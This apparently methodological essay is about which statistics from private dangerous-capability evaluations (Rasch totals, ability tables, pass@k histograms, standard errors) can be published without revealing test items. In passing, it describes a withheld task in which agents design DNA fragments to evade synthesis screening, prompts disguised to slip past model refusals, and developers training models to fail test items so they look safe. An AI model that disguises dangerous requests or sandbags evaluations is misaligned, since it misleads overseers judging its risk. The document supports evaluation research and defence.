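# Which summary statistics of dangerous-capability evaluations can be released without exposing the test items

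## What an evaluation run produces, why items are kept secret, and what a sufficient statistic is

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, things that could cause very large harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Developers, government institutes and outside research groups run them on new models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for them. It argued that the results should inform decisions about whether to train a model, whether to deploy it and how tightly to guard it, and that developers should report the results to outsiders.

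Many of these tests are private, which makes their results awkward to report. An item is one question or task together with its answer key or grading rule, and a private test is one whose items stay unpublished. The public gets a number, perhaps a mean score, and readers must decide how much weight to give it without seeing the items. The testers must decide which numbers to release. A more useful number does not always reveal more about the items. Statistics has an exact concept for usefulness, the sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all the information the data hold about a stated quantity. Testers cannot use this concept to judge how much a number reveals about the items.

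### One run, from prompt to percentage

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in enough detail to follow. Its test has three tasks for AI agents, which are language models with software tools. In one task, the agent must program a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA by Gibson assembly, a routine method in molecular biology. The agent receives a prompt that sets the task, along with a command line, a Python interpreter, biology software, web search and a simulator of the robot. It works for as long as it needs and submits a script. A grading program then checks the script against fixed criteria: whether the code runs and whether the incubation, DNA volumes and reagents are correct. Each criterion met earns part of the credit. Liu and colleagues ran every model ten times on each task and averaged the scores.

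A run like this leaves several layers of data behind, and they differ greatly in how much of an item they show.

| Layer | What it holds | How much of an item it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The question or task, with its answer key or grading rule | All of it |
| Transcript | The prompt, the model's working, its use of tools, its answer | The whole question, and often a worked solution |
| Prompt | The text the model receives, including any wording meant to draw the skill out | The question without the key |
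| Labels | Topic, type of pathogen, assumed skill of the person asking | The subject |
| Response matrix | One row per model, one column per item, a score in each cell | How hard the item is and which models manage it, but no text |
| Summary statistic | A total, a mean, a table of counts | Usually nothing about any one item, unless the test is very short |

The transcript is arguably the most sensitive material in an evaluation, because a successful one contains a working script. The answer key to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and the key to the robot task is a checklist.

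Testers have to make the finest judgements about the middle layers. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 biology prompts to 52 models. Their test measures whether models refuse dangerous requests, not whether they could fulfil them, but it produces the same kinds of data as a capability evaluation. For the 398 prompts that a model ought to refuse, they print a grid with a column for each prompt and a row for each model, coloured by whether the model refused in at least seven of ten tries. This grid is a coarse response matrix. It lets readers see that nearly every model answers certain prompts without revealing what those prompts are. The group was more careful with labels. Most of the models answered every prompt in one theme, which the paper calls only "CA-1", withholding its subject for safety. Presumably the group considered the pattern harmless on its own but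 thought that naming the topic would reveal a gap in almost everyone's safeguards.

*BioDisclose* (2026), another biomedical safety benchmark, similarly separates sensitive text from releasable data within each record. It may redact sensitive prompts and responses, but it keeps the graders' labels and an identifier for the domain, scenario, elicitation style and variant, so that other people can recompute the aggregate results and group them by scenario without reading the text.

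The statistics at the bottom of the table expose little about the test items, but they are sometimes uninformative. The most sensitive task in ABC-Bench, Screening Evasion, requires the agent to design DNA fragments that would evade the checks synthesis companies run on their orders. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt and publish the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.78, against 0.22 for human experts. Nobody can recover the prompt's wording from that average. But because the grader gives partial credit, a model could score 0.78 by solving most variants of the task outright and failing the rest, or by solving none outright and missing a criterion or so every time. Those are very different findings for anyone worried about evasion of DNA screening, and the mean does not distinguish them.

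### Why testers hold the items back

An item can be an information hazard, meaning a risk of harm from spreading true information. A good item on a dangerous skill identifies a real obstacle to building a weapon, and its answer key shows how to overcome it. Shevlane and colleagues also worry about elicitation methods, such as prompts that bring out a model's hidden abilities, since a person with bad intentions could use them on similar models. The Screening Evasion prompt is sensitive both as an item and as an elicitation method. Its developers note that no published protocol exists for the task, and they worded the prompt to hide its purpose from the model. Several recent models detected the purpose and refused every time, but others complied. Publishing the prompt would therefore give people a way to disguise a dangerous request that has already worked on some models.

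Items can also be used to train models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and Shevlane and colleagues point out that other people could fine-tune their own models on a dangerous-capability dataset. The items are good for training, as they are for testing, because experts chose the problems, other experts checked the answers, and in the automated cases a program can mark each new attempt. How much a few hundred items would teach a model is uncertain, and it surely varies with the kind of item, since a multiple-choice letter teaches less than a worked protocol.

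Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. It can inflate the model's score, because the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a well-known sign of it: GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. Contamination usually happens by accident, when someone posts the items online and they end up in the data for a later training run. Shevlane and colleagues also consider deliberate contamination, in which a developer trains a model to pass an outside audit, and compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. On a test of dangerous skills, deliberate contamination would lower the score, since a developer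 who wants to look safe would train the model to fail or refuse exactly the items on the test. In both cases, the score no longer indicates how the model behaves on anything else.

Secrecy protects against this only in part, because a test has to show its items to the thing it tests. Truong and colleagues compare AI tests with the SAT, the American college admission exam. A student sees the questions once and forgets most of them. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the full text of every item is sent there, and the developer may log it. People see items too. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help beginners with biology tests, agreed not to share the questions outside the study. Marshall and colleagues keep some of their prompts out of circulation. If a later model does markedly better on the circulated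 prompts than on the held-out ones, contamination is the likely explanation.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *The WMDP Benchmark* that private testing limits scientific work on measuring and reducing misuse, and they published all 4,157 of their multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical hazards. They could do so because the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and because they screened out sensitive and export-controlled material before release. Testing indirectly in this way supports weaker conclusions. By their own account, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. A test of the hazardous knowledge itself would support a stronger conclusion, but its makers could not publish the questions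 openly.

### What items cost, and what figures cost

Items are too expensive for a tester to publish each batch after use and write another. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on theirs, or about $48 a question, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Those were four-option questions for a public test, so $48 is better read as a minimum than as a typical cost. For BioTIER, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and every prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review and receive consensus approval.

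Test items also take labour after they are written. A score on a hard biology task means little without human scores to compare it with, so Liu and colleagues paid qualified biologists $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours a task. The three tasks took 175 person-hours in all. Experts also have to grade answers that no program can grade. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) studied whether AI helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It drew on 46 technical and 32 operational experts, and each attack plan received four to six separate gradings.

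When an item leaks, its owner pays some of this cost again to replace it. Because the replacement is a different item, scores from before and after the change are not scores on the same test unless someone runs the older models on the new item. Money can't fix this if developers have withdrawn those models. Truong and colleagues conclude that private content needs active upkeep, through rotating hidden datasets, adding new items or limiting repeated exposure.

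Transcripts are also hard to release because somebody has to read them first. In the main BioTIER panel, 52 models each received 398 should-refuse prompts ten times, which produced 206,960 responses. An expert who spent one minute on each would need about 3,450 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, and a minute is little time to judge whether a technical answer contains something dangerous. Software could filter out the obvious refusals, but an expert would still have to read the rest.

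A summary statistic avoids nearly all of this work, because the tester has already computed it. Somebody should still check whether the figure reveals anything sensitive, but that means judging only one number. This saving in effort is the main practical argument for studying summaries closely. If outsiders could learn most of what they legitimately want to know from a short list of figures, testers would have little excuse for withholding it.

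### Sufficient statistics

In the early 1920s, the statistician R. A. Fisher worked out when a summary of data loses no information about an unknown quantity. Suppose a coin has the same unknown chance θ of heads on every toss, and ten independent tosses give seven heads and three tails. Any particular sequence with seven heads has probability θ⁷(1−θ)³, and there are 120 such sequences. Given that there were seven heads, each sequence therefore has a 1 in 120 chance, whatever the value of θ. Once we know the number of heads, the order of the tosses gives no further information about θ.

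A summary T(x) of the full data x is a sufficient statistic for a parameter θ if the probability of x, given the value of T(x), does not depend on θ.

Checking this directly can be tedious, and the Fisher–Neyman factorisation theorem offers a shortcut. T is sufficient for θ exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors:

p(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x)

Here p(x | θ) is the probability of the data x if the unknown quantity equals θ. The factor g can depend on θ, but it depends on the data only through the summary T(x). The factor h can depend on any detail of the data but not on θ. For the coin, T is the number of heads, g is θ^T (1−θ)^(10−T), and h is 1.

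The summary is enough because the factor h cancels when an analyst compares two hypotheses. Suppose one is that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and the other is that it is fair. She divides the probability of the data under the first by their probability under the second. Since h is the same in both, the ratio depends only on g. With seven heads in ten tosses, the ratio is about 2.3 to 1 in favour of the loaded coin, whether she has the whole sequence or knows only that seven of the ten tosses were heads.

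Allan Birnbaum turned this into a rule about evidence in 1962. He wrote Ev(E, x) for the evidence about θ that an experiment E yields when its outcome is x. Under his sufficiency principle, if T is sufficient for θ in E, two outcomes x and y with T(x) = T(y) give the same evidence about θ, so Ev(E, x) = Ev(E, y). His second premise was the conditionality principle, that when chance decides which of two experiments to perform, only the one performed matters to the evidence. From these he derived the likelihood principle, that all the evidence about θ lies in p(x | θ) taken as a function of θ. Much of the dispute over his proof has been about conditionality, which Birnbaum had rejected by 1969. Statisticians of almost every school accept sufficiency, and it is the only part of the proof that a tester with a private test needs.

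The principle is attractive to such a tester because it would entitle her to tell an outsider that they now have all the information she has about this quantity.

### What sufficiency leaves open

Her claim would hold for one quantity under one statistical model. If ten measurements come from a bell curve of known width, their mean is sufficient for its centre. If the width is also unknown, the analyst needs the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. If the measurements are spread evenly between zero and an unknown upper limit, the largest is sufficient for that limit and the mean is not. Test items differ in difficulty, so whether a total score is sufficient for an AI model's ability depends on what one assumes about those differences. It is sufficient under the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Sufficiency also depends on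 the quantity being estimated, so a total that is sufficient for ability does not show which skills the AI model has.

The analyst also chooses what counts as the data x in the definition, and in an evaluation x is normally the scores. Scoring a transcript discards much of its information. Marshall and colleagues record only whether a model gave the substance of what the prompt asked for, and they acknowledge that this leaves out whether the answer was accurate or usable. A summary could be sufficient with respect to their scores and still omit what a biosecurity expert would most like to know.

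A reader can't apply any of this without knowing how the tester computed the figure. Truong and colleagues want the design of the test public, but they would keep the aggregation procedure private, along with the questions and answer keys, because developers can tune their models to a known scoring rule. That may be sensible for a leaderboard, but it defeats the purpose of a dangerous-capability score, since nobody can say what a total is sufficient for if its weights are secret.

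A sufficient statistic also cannot be used to test the model on which its sufficiency depends. Suppose the ten tosses came out as seven heads in a row and then three tails in a row. The count of heads is still seven, but anyone who saw the sequence would start to wonder whether the chance of heads had stayed the same throughout. Only two of the 120 possible orders have a single switch between heads and tails, so under the model such an order should turn up once in every sixty sequences with seven heads. The evidence against the model is entirely in the order, which the count omits. Similarly, a wrong answer key or a batch of leaked items in a private test may affect the pattern of scores across items without leaving any recognisable sign in the total. An outsider who has only the total must take the statistical model on trust or get some further figure that bears on it.

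Sufficiency also doesn't determine whether a figure is safe to publish. It is defined in terms of the data, a statistical model and a quantity of interest, and doesn't account for how a malicious reader might use the figure. The complete response matrix is always a sufficient statistic because it contains all of the scores. Even the smallest possible summary can do harm. Shevlane and colleagues recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that one could be built.

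## A total score on a private test

Suppose a tester reports only that an AI model answered 41 of 60 private questions correctly, without saying which 41. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of human testing, have worked out when the missing detail doesn't matter at all. The conditions are stricter than the everyday use of percentages suggests.

### When the total loses nothing

The Rasch model takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each test taker a single ability θ and each item j a single difficulty b_j, and nothing else affects the chance of a right answer:

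P(x_j = 1 | θ) = exp(θ − b_j) / (1 + exp(θ − b_j))

Here x_j is 1 for a right answer to item j and 0 for a wrong one. A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty gets it right half the time, and each further unit of ability, which psychometricians call a logit, multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The model also assumes that the answers are independent of one another once the ability is given, so the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, carry out the multiplication. Writing S for the total number of right answers, it comes to

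p(x | θ) = [exp(θS) / Π_j (1 + exp(θ − b_j))] · exp(−Σ_j x_j b_j)

The factor in square brackets contains θ and depends on the answers only through their sum. The last factor depends on which items the model got right, but not on θ. The total is therefore a sufficient statistic for ability, by the factorisation theorem. If the Rasch model holds, a tester who publishes "41 of 60" has released all the information the answers contain about θ.

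When two models have the same total score, the one that solved harder items deserves no more credit, though many people find this hard to believe. Suppose a test has an easy item of difficulty −1 and a hard item of difficulty 1, and a model gets exactly one of them right. It is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to have solved the easy item as the hard one, and this ratio is the same for weak and strong models. Knowing which item the model solved therefore doesn't help us judge its ability, because failing the easy item cancels the extra credit for solving the hard one.

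Truong and Koyejo point out that a person may answer the same question differently on another day, whereas an AI model set to give its most likely output often repeats itself exactly. For such a model, the "chance" of success has to describe how often it succeeds across items of a given difficulty, rather than across repeats of one item.

### The converse

Fischer and Molenaar's 1995 book on Rasch models includes the converse theorem: if the total score is sufficient for ability, the Rasch model must hold. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) restate it, with a short proof, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*.

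Two sets of answers have the same total if they differ only in that the first has item j right and item k wrong and the second has the reverse. When we divide the probability of the first by that of the second, every other item cancels, leaving the odds of success on item j divided by the odds on item k. If the total is sufficient, this ratio cannot change with ability, so the log-odds of the two items differ by the same amount for every test taker. This holds for any pair of items, so each item's log-odds must be a common function of ability plus a constant specific to that item. Writing the common function as θ and the constant as −b_j gives the Rasch formula. The proof needs right-or-wrong scoring and independent answers, but it assumes nothing else about the shape of the curves.

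In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues conclude that a field that measures ability by mean scores has tacitly assumed the Rasch model, and they use that assumption to look for faulty items. Their conclusion slightly overstates what testers assume, since testers can publish a total while knowing that it loses some information. Truong and colleagues also grant that real benchmarks may only approximately measure a single ability, in which case the total is not exactly sufficient.

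It is also less serious for a total to lose information than to mislead people. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025) defend the total on this ground in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*. In a wide range of models besides Rasch's, test takers with a higher total are, as a group, more likely to lie above any given level of ability. A reader who wants only a rough ordering of AI models can usually rely on totals even when they are not sufficient statistics.

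Psychometricians still disagree about what to do when the Rasch model does not fit. Truong and Koyejo describe one school that treats the model as a requirement and discards the items that violate it, and another that keeps the items and fits a richer model. The stricter policy is unusually attractive for a private test, because a tester who discards items until the Rasch model fits can then justify publishing the total as a summary of the results. But the discarded items may include the ones that separate strong AI models from weak ones most sharply, and she would want to keep these if a deployment decision depended on the result.

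### Turning a total into an ability estimate

A score of 41 out of 60 means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. A score-to-ability table solves this problem. For each possible total, the tester finds the ability θ at which the expected number of right answers, Σ_j P_j, equals that total, where P_j is the chance of answering item j correctly at that ability. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Its standard error is 1/√(Σ_j P_j(1 − P_j)).

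Take an invented test with twenty items at difficulty −1, twenty at 0 and twenty at 1. Some rows of its table would be:

| Right answers out of 60 | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.80 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 41 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 1.82 | 0.36 |
| 55 | 2.66 | 0.48 |
| 59 | 4.38 | 1.01 |

If every item had been one logit harder, 41 right answers would have meant an ability of 1.89. Readers can also see from the table where the test stops measuring well. Going from 55 to 59 right answers raises the estimate by 1.7 logits and doubles the standard error, and a perfect score has no finite estimate. This matters most for the strongest models on a dangerous-capability test, because a score near the top shows that a model is at least very good but not how good.

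The tester can publish such a table without printing any items. With effort, a reader might infer the rough spread of item difficulties from it, but not the items' text or topics. The tester can also make a new table whenever she replaces a leaked item. If enough old items remain to link the two scales, totals on the old and new versions convert to the same unit of ability, so replacing items does much less damage to comparisons over time.

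The difficulties have to come from somewhere, and in practice they come from the answers of the AI models themselves. Let r_i be the total for model i and s_j the item total, meaning the number of models that solved item j. The probability of the complete response matrix then depends on the scores only through

Σ_i θ_i r_i − Σ_j b_j s_j

so the two sets of totals together are sufficient for all the abilities and all the difficulties. With twelve models and sixty items, 72 totals replace 720 cells. An outsider who cares only about the abilities needs even less. Items with the same total get the same estimated difficulty, so it is enough to know how many items no model solved, how many one model solved, and so on up to twelve. The tester could publish these thirteen counts alongside the twelve model totals, and anyone could refit the Rasch abilities from those 25 numbers.

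Estimates of difficulty from so few models will be rough. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, stress that the precision of item estimates depends mainly on the number of distinct models, which is often small compared with the number of items. Asking a model the same question many times reduces noise in its answers but does not add another test taker. The standard errors in a score-to-ability table are somewhat too small because they are calculated as if the difficulties were known exactly. A tester who publishes such a table ought to say how many models were used to estimate the difficulties.

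### Items that deserve different weights

Items also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. On a question with a confusing prompt, strong models may do only slightly better than weak ones, while a well-made question may separate them almost completely. The two-parameter logistic model gives each item a slope a_j to allow for this:

P(x_j = 1 | θ) = exp(a_j(θ − b_j)) / (1 + exp(a_j(θ − b_j)))

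If we multiply out as before, θ and the answers now appear together only in the factor exp(θ Σ_j a_j x_j). So when the slopes are known, the weighted sum Σ_j a_j x_j is sufficient for θ, while the plain total is sufficient only when all the slopes are equal.

On a test of four items with slopes 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, one model solves only the first two items and a second model solves only the last two. Both get two out of four right, but their weighted scores are 1.5 and 3.5. If all four items have difficulty 0, the ability estimates are −0.58 and 0.58. With only four items, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.8, so the gap is weak evidence that the models differ, but the same imbalance across a long test would be convincing. The total can even rank two models in the wrong order. A third model that solves only the first three items has more right answers than the second but a lower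 weighted score of 3.

A weighted score reveals more than a total. Anyone who knows the four slopes and hears that a model solved two items for a weighted score of 1.5 can tell which two they were. Slopes fitted to real data run to many decimal places, so almost any two sets of answers have different weighted scores, and a score published at full precision effectively encodes the model's whole row of the response matrix. This reveals no question text, but a tester who meant to withhold item-level results would have released them by accident. On a sixty-item test, she can round the weighted score to one decimal place and lose almost no information about ability. Alternatively, she can publish the ability estimate, suitably rounded, with its standard error.

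Slopes are also harder to estimate than difficulties, and a dozen models may not be enough to estimate them well. A weighted score with poorly estimated weights can be less reliable than the plain total.

Weights cannot help when a test measures several abilities at once. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They studied safe behaviour rather than dangerous capability, but the statistics are the same. They found three broad traits, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests ranked models in roughly the opposite order to one that rewards answering harmless requests, so adding their scores together partly cancels both. Models that were close on all the summaries still differed on many items. In 41 pairs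 of models with abilities too similar for a 40-item test to separate, the two models disagreed on a median of 1,052 items.

A private test that mixes virology with chemistry may have the same problem, which the tester can fix by publishing a subtotal for each subject. If the Rasch model holds within each subject, the two subtotals are sufficient statistics for the two abilities, and publishing them reveals hardly more about the test items than publishing one total.

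### Guessing

Multiple-choice items undo even the weighted sum. A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the usual approach puts a floor c under the curve:

P(x_j = 1 | θ) = c + (1 − c) · exp(θ − b_j) / (1 + exp(θ − b_j))

The chance of success therefore starts at c and climbs towards 1 as ability increases. The odds of success on item j are now (c + exp(θ − b_j)) / (1 − c). With the two items of difficulty −1 and 1, a very strong model is still about 7.4 times as likely to solve only the easy item as only the hard one. For a very weak model the two outcomes are equally likely, because it is guessing on both. The ratio depends on ability, so which item the model solved is now evidence about its ability.

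The weight of a right answer in effect depends on the model's unknown ability. With a floor of 0.25, the weight is about 0.97 when the model's ability is two logits above the item's difficulty, 0.80 when they are equal and 0.35 when the ability is two logits below. A right answer on an item far above the model's level is probably a lucky guess, so it gets little weight. No list of fixed weights can reproduce this for all models, so no single sum is sufficient. If two models have the same total, the one whose right answers were on easier items gets the higher ability estimate, contrary to what most people expect.

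### FUSE, a bank of 3,773 items

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets readers compare total scores with ability estimates on a real test. FUSE is a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and its knowledge test put 3,773 four-option questions (1,938 in biology and 1,835 in chemistry) to 12 commercial models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues estimated abilities separately for the two subjects, using a Rasch-type model with the guessing floor fixed at 0.25. They kept all the slopes equal because 12 models were too few to estimate a separate slope for each question. For every model they report raw accuracy beside the ability estimate and its standard error, which lies between 0.09 and 0.16 logits.

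They explain that two models with identical totals can receive different estimates "because the items differ in difficulty". The result also depends on the guessing floor, since items differ in difficulty under the plain Rasch model too, which has no such floor, and there equal totals always give equal estimates.

In this data it makes very little. The two measures rank the 12 models identically in chemistry. In biology the rank correlation is 0.986, and the only disagreements are two pairs of neighbours that change places. The four models involved were:

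| Model | Biology, % right | Biology, ability | Chemistry, % right | Chemistry, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.6 | 0.82 | 74.3 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.7 | 0.77 | 71.2 | −0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2 | −0.29 | 75.7 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4 | −0.37 | 78.6 | 1.11 |

In each pair, the biology accuracies differ by a tenth or two of a percentage point, or a handful of items, and the ability estimates differ by less than the standard error of either. Anyone who saw only the raw percentages would have learned practically the same ranking. They could also have worked out a rough margin of error from the percentage and the number of items, although Jin and colleagues cite the lack of one as a reason not to rely on raw accuracy.

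The correlation between accuracy and ability falls to 0.819 when all 24 results from both subjects are ranked together. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has nearly the same accuracy in both subjects, but its ability is −0.37 in biology and 1.11 in chemistry. Jin and colleagues set the difficulty of each item from the share of the 12 models that solved it, so in both subjects an ability of zero means roughly an average member of this group. The models averaged 80 per cent in biology and 71 per cent in chemistry, which puts Opus 4.8 slightly below average in biology and well above it in chemistry. The abilities therefore cannot show that a model knows more biology than chemistry in any absolute sense, though the paper compares them in that way. They show where the model stands among the twelve, which a reader could also work out by subtracting each subject's average from the raw percentages.

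A more serious limit on the total is that, by the group's own count, only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specific hazards, and the rest cover prerequisite basic science. On those 304, DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces GPT-5.5 in first place, but its 1.3-point lead is smaller than the sampling error on so few items, and the overall ranking barely changes. Accuracy, however, is up to 7.3 points lower on the hazard questions than on the whole bank. The paper reports each model's score on the hazard questions, which is probably more useful than the ability estimate to a reader worried about weapons.

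Jin and colleagues withhold the question bank, the full prompts and the raw outputs, and offer the code, redacted prompt templates and documentation on request. The questions are at best partly secret, because they come from existing datasets such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the paper describes the bank as public. It is unclear whether the item-level scores are available. A note to one table lists them as open, but the appendix on availability mentions neither them nor the item difficulties. An outsider needs at least one of the two to recompute the abilities.

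The group could fix that without releasing either the questions or the full matrix. With twelve models, the number that solved a given item can take only thirteen values, from 0 to 12, and the method assigns the same difficulty to every item that three or fewer models solved. That leaves at most ten difficulty levels in each subject. Once the difficulties are set, the only part of a model's answers that affects its ability estimate is how many items it got right at each level. A table of those counts for all 12 models and both subjects, with the number of items at each level, would contain about 260 numbers. Anyone could then recompute every published ability and standard error, and refit the data without the guessing floor to see whether the floor mattered.

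## Success counts when a model tries each item many times

Jin and colleagues' accuracy scores are based on one answer to each question, but someone misusing a model can try many times. An attacker can set a model on the same computer system a hundred times, discard ninety-nine failures and use the one exploit that works. The model's average success rate would be 1 per cent. Pass@k is a better measure of the danger from such an attacker. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over items. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the same calculation to ordinary problems and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse.

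Extra attempts help only a person who can recognise a success. A program can often check an exploit in seconds, but someone who cannot tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one gains little from having fifty of them. The ordinary success rate better reflects how much the model helps that person. Testers can't know which kind of person will misuse the model, so it makes sense to release figures that let readers calculate both that rate and the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

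### From attempts to a count

If a model has an unknown chance p of solving an item and the tester makes n independent attempts, the success count c is a sufficient statistic for p, as with the coin tosses. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI tests with repeated attempts in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*. They ran 20 models 80 times on each of the 30 questions in a mathematics contest, producing 48,000 right-or-wrong results. These results can be reduced to 600 counts, one for each model and question, without losing anything that a Rasch analysis would use.

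For one item, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The obvious estimate puts c/n in place of p, but for k above 1 it comes out too low on average, and on a dangerous-capability test that is an error in the comforting direction. In the 2021 paper on Codex, a code-writing model, Chen and colleagues proposed an estimate without this bias:

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of those choices, C(n−c, k) contain only failures, so the formula gives the fraction with at least one success. It is right on average because any k of the n independent attempts are as likely to include a success as k new ones. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this in a similar way and shows that no unbiased estimate exists when k is larger than n. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the formula gives 1 − 126/252, or 50 per cent, while the biased version gives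 41 per cent.

All of this requires independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who apply the formula to the test cases within a single submission, as though each case were another attempt. A model that always gives its most likely answer has in effect made one attempt, however many times the tester runs it.

### The histogram

A list of success counts, one per item, is still a row of item-level data, and the tester may not want to release it. For pass@k she doesn't have to. Let M be the number of items and H_c the number of items on which the model succeeded exactly c times. Items with the same count contribute the same amount to the average, so we can collect them together:

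pass@k = (1/M) · Σ_c H_c · [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)], with c running from 0 to n

The pass@k estimate now depends on the items only through the histogram H_0, H_1, …, H_n, and these n + 1 whole numbers determine it for every k up to n. With ten attempts per item, the histogram has eleven numbers whether the test has sixty items or six thousand, and none is attached to a named item.

The histogram can also be calculated from the pass@k curve. The share of items the model never solved, H_0/M, is 100 per cent minus pass@n. Given H_0, pass@(n−1) yields H_1, pass@(n−2) then yields H_2, and so on. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove the general equivalence. A tester who has published the number of items and an unrounded pass@k curve up to n therefore gains nothing by withholding the histogram.

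In a hypothetical test, two models each try ten items ten times. Model A succeeds once on every item, while Model B succeeds all ten times on one item and never on the other nine.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 10 items with 1 success | 9 items with 0, 1 item with 10 |
| Mean success rate (pass@1) | 10% | 10% |
| pass@2 | 20% | 10% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 10% |
| pass@10 | 100% | 10% |
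| Chance that two attempts both succeed | 0% | 10% |

A patient attacker should much prefer model A, but one who needs the same result every time should prefer B if his task is like the one item that B can do. A reader who had only the mean and assumed all items were equally hard would calculate an incorrect pass@5 of 41 per cent for each model.

Real results can differ in this way too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, which tests AI agents on business tasks with 20 attempts at each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, used it to compare a model before and after further training. Training raised the mean success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business areas, but pass@5 and pass@20 showed no clear change. On a test of dangerous skills, this pattern would suggest that the newer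 model saves a persistent attacker time but makes few new tasks possible.

The two Thinkingbox papers also use different formulas to estimate the chance that all k attempts succeed. Milletarì and Kundu prefer an unbiased one, while *One Success Isn't Reliability* keeps a biased one because the unbiased estimate is zero for any item with fewer than k successes. Outsiders can compute either estimate from the histogram. They can also compute the Bayesian estimates and credible intervals that *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses instead of pass@k, since for right-or-wrong items these depend on the same counts.

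The histogram also gives some evidence about whether the attempts were independent, which the mean of 10 per cent does not. Model A succeeded exactly once in ten attempts on every one of the ten items. If the attempts were independent, the chance of exactly one success in ten would be at most 39 per cent, whatever the item's success rate, so the chance of that result on all ten items would be at most about 1 in 13,000. Such a histogram in a real report would be a reason to ask whether the attempts were independent.

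If the items are random draws from a large pool, the histogram is a sufficient statistic for the distribution of success rates in the pool, but not for the success rate of a particular item, since nobody can tell which count belongs to that item. The histogram will also tend to look more spread out than the underlying rates. If a model had exactly a 50 per cent chance on every item, about one item in nine would still show fewer than three or more than seven successes in ten tries. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a correction for this that needs only the counts.

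### Two margins of error

A published score needs a margin of error, and the right one depends on what the score is supposed to describe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its report AI 800-3, which it summarises in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the items in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar items from which the test is sampled. The two usually have similar estimates but quite different margins of error. Using results from 22 models on public benchmarks, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

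The histogram yields a standard error for each. For the fixed test, the only uncertainty comes from the luck of the individual attempts. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the mean m is

SE_fixed = (1/M) · √( Σ_c H_c · (c/n)(1 − c/n) / (n − 1) )

For the wider population, the items themselves are also a matter of luck. If the tester drew them independently, then

SE_population = √( Σ_c H_c · (c/n − m)² / (M(M − 1)) )

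These are versions, rewritten for a histogram, of variance formulas that Milletarì and Kundu derive. To see how far apart they can be, take an invented test of 60 items with ten attempts at each:

| Successes out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 30 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The mean is 30 per cent, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point for the fixed test and 5.2 points for the population. An outsider who knew only that the model succeeded in 180 of 600 attempts would probably treat them as independent trials and calculate a standard error of 1.9 points, which is too large for the fixed test and much too small for the population. Running the model many more times on the same 60 items would shrink the fixed-test standard error towards zero but reduce the population one only to about 5.1 points, because most of that uncertainty comes from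 having just 60 items.

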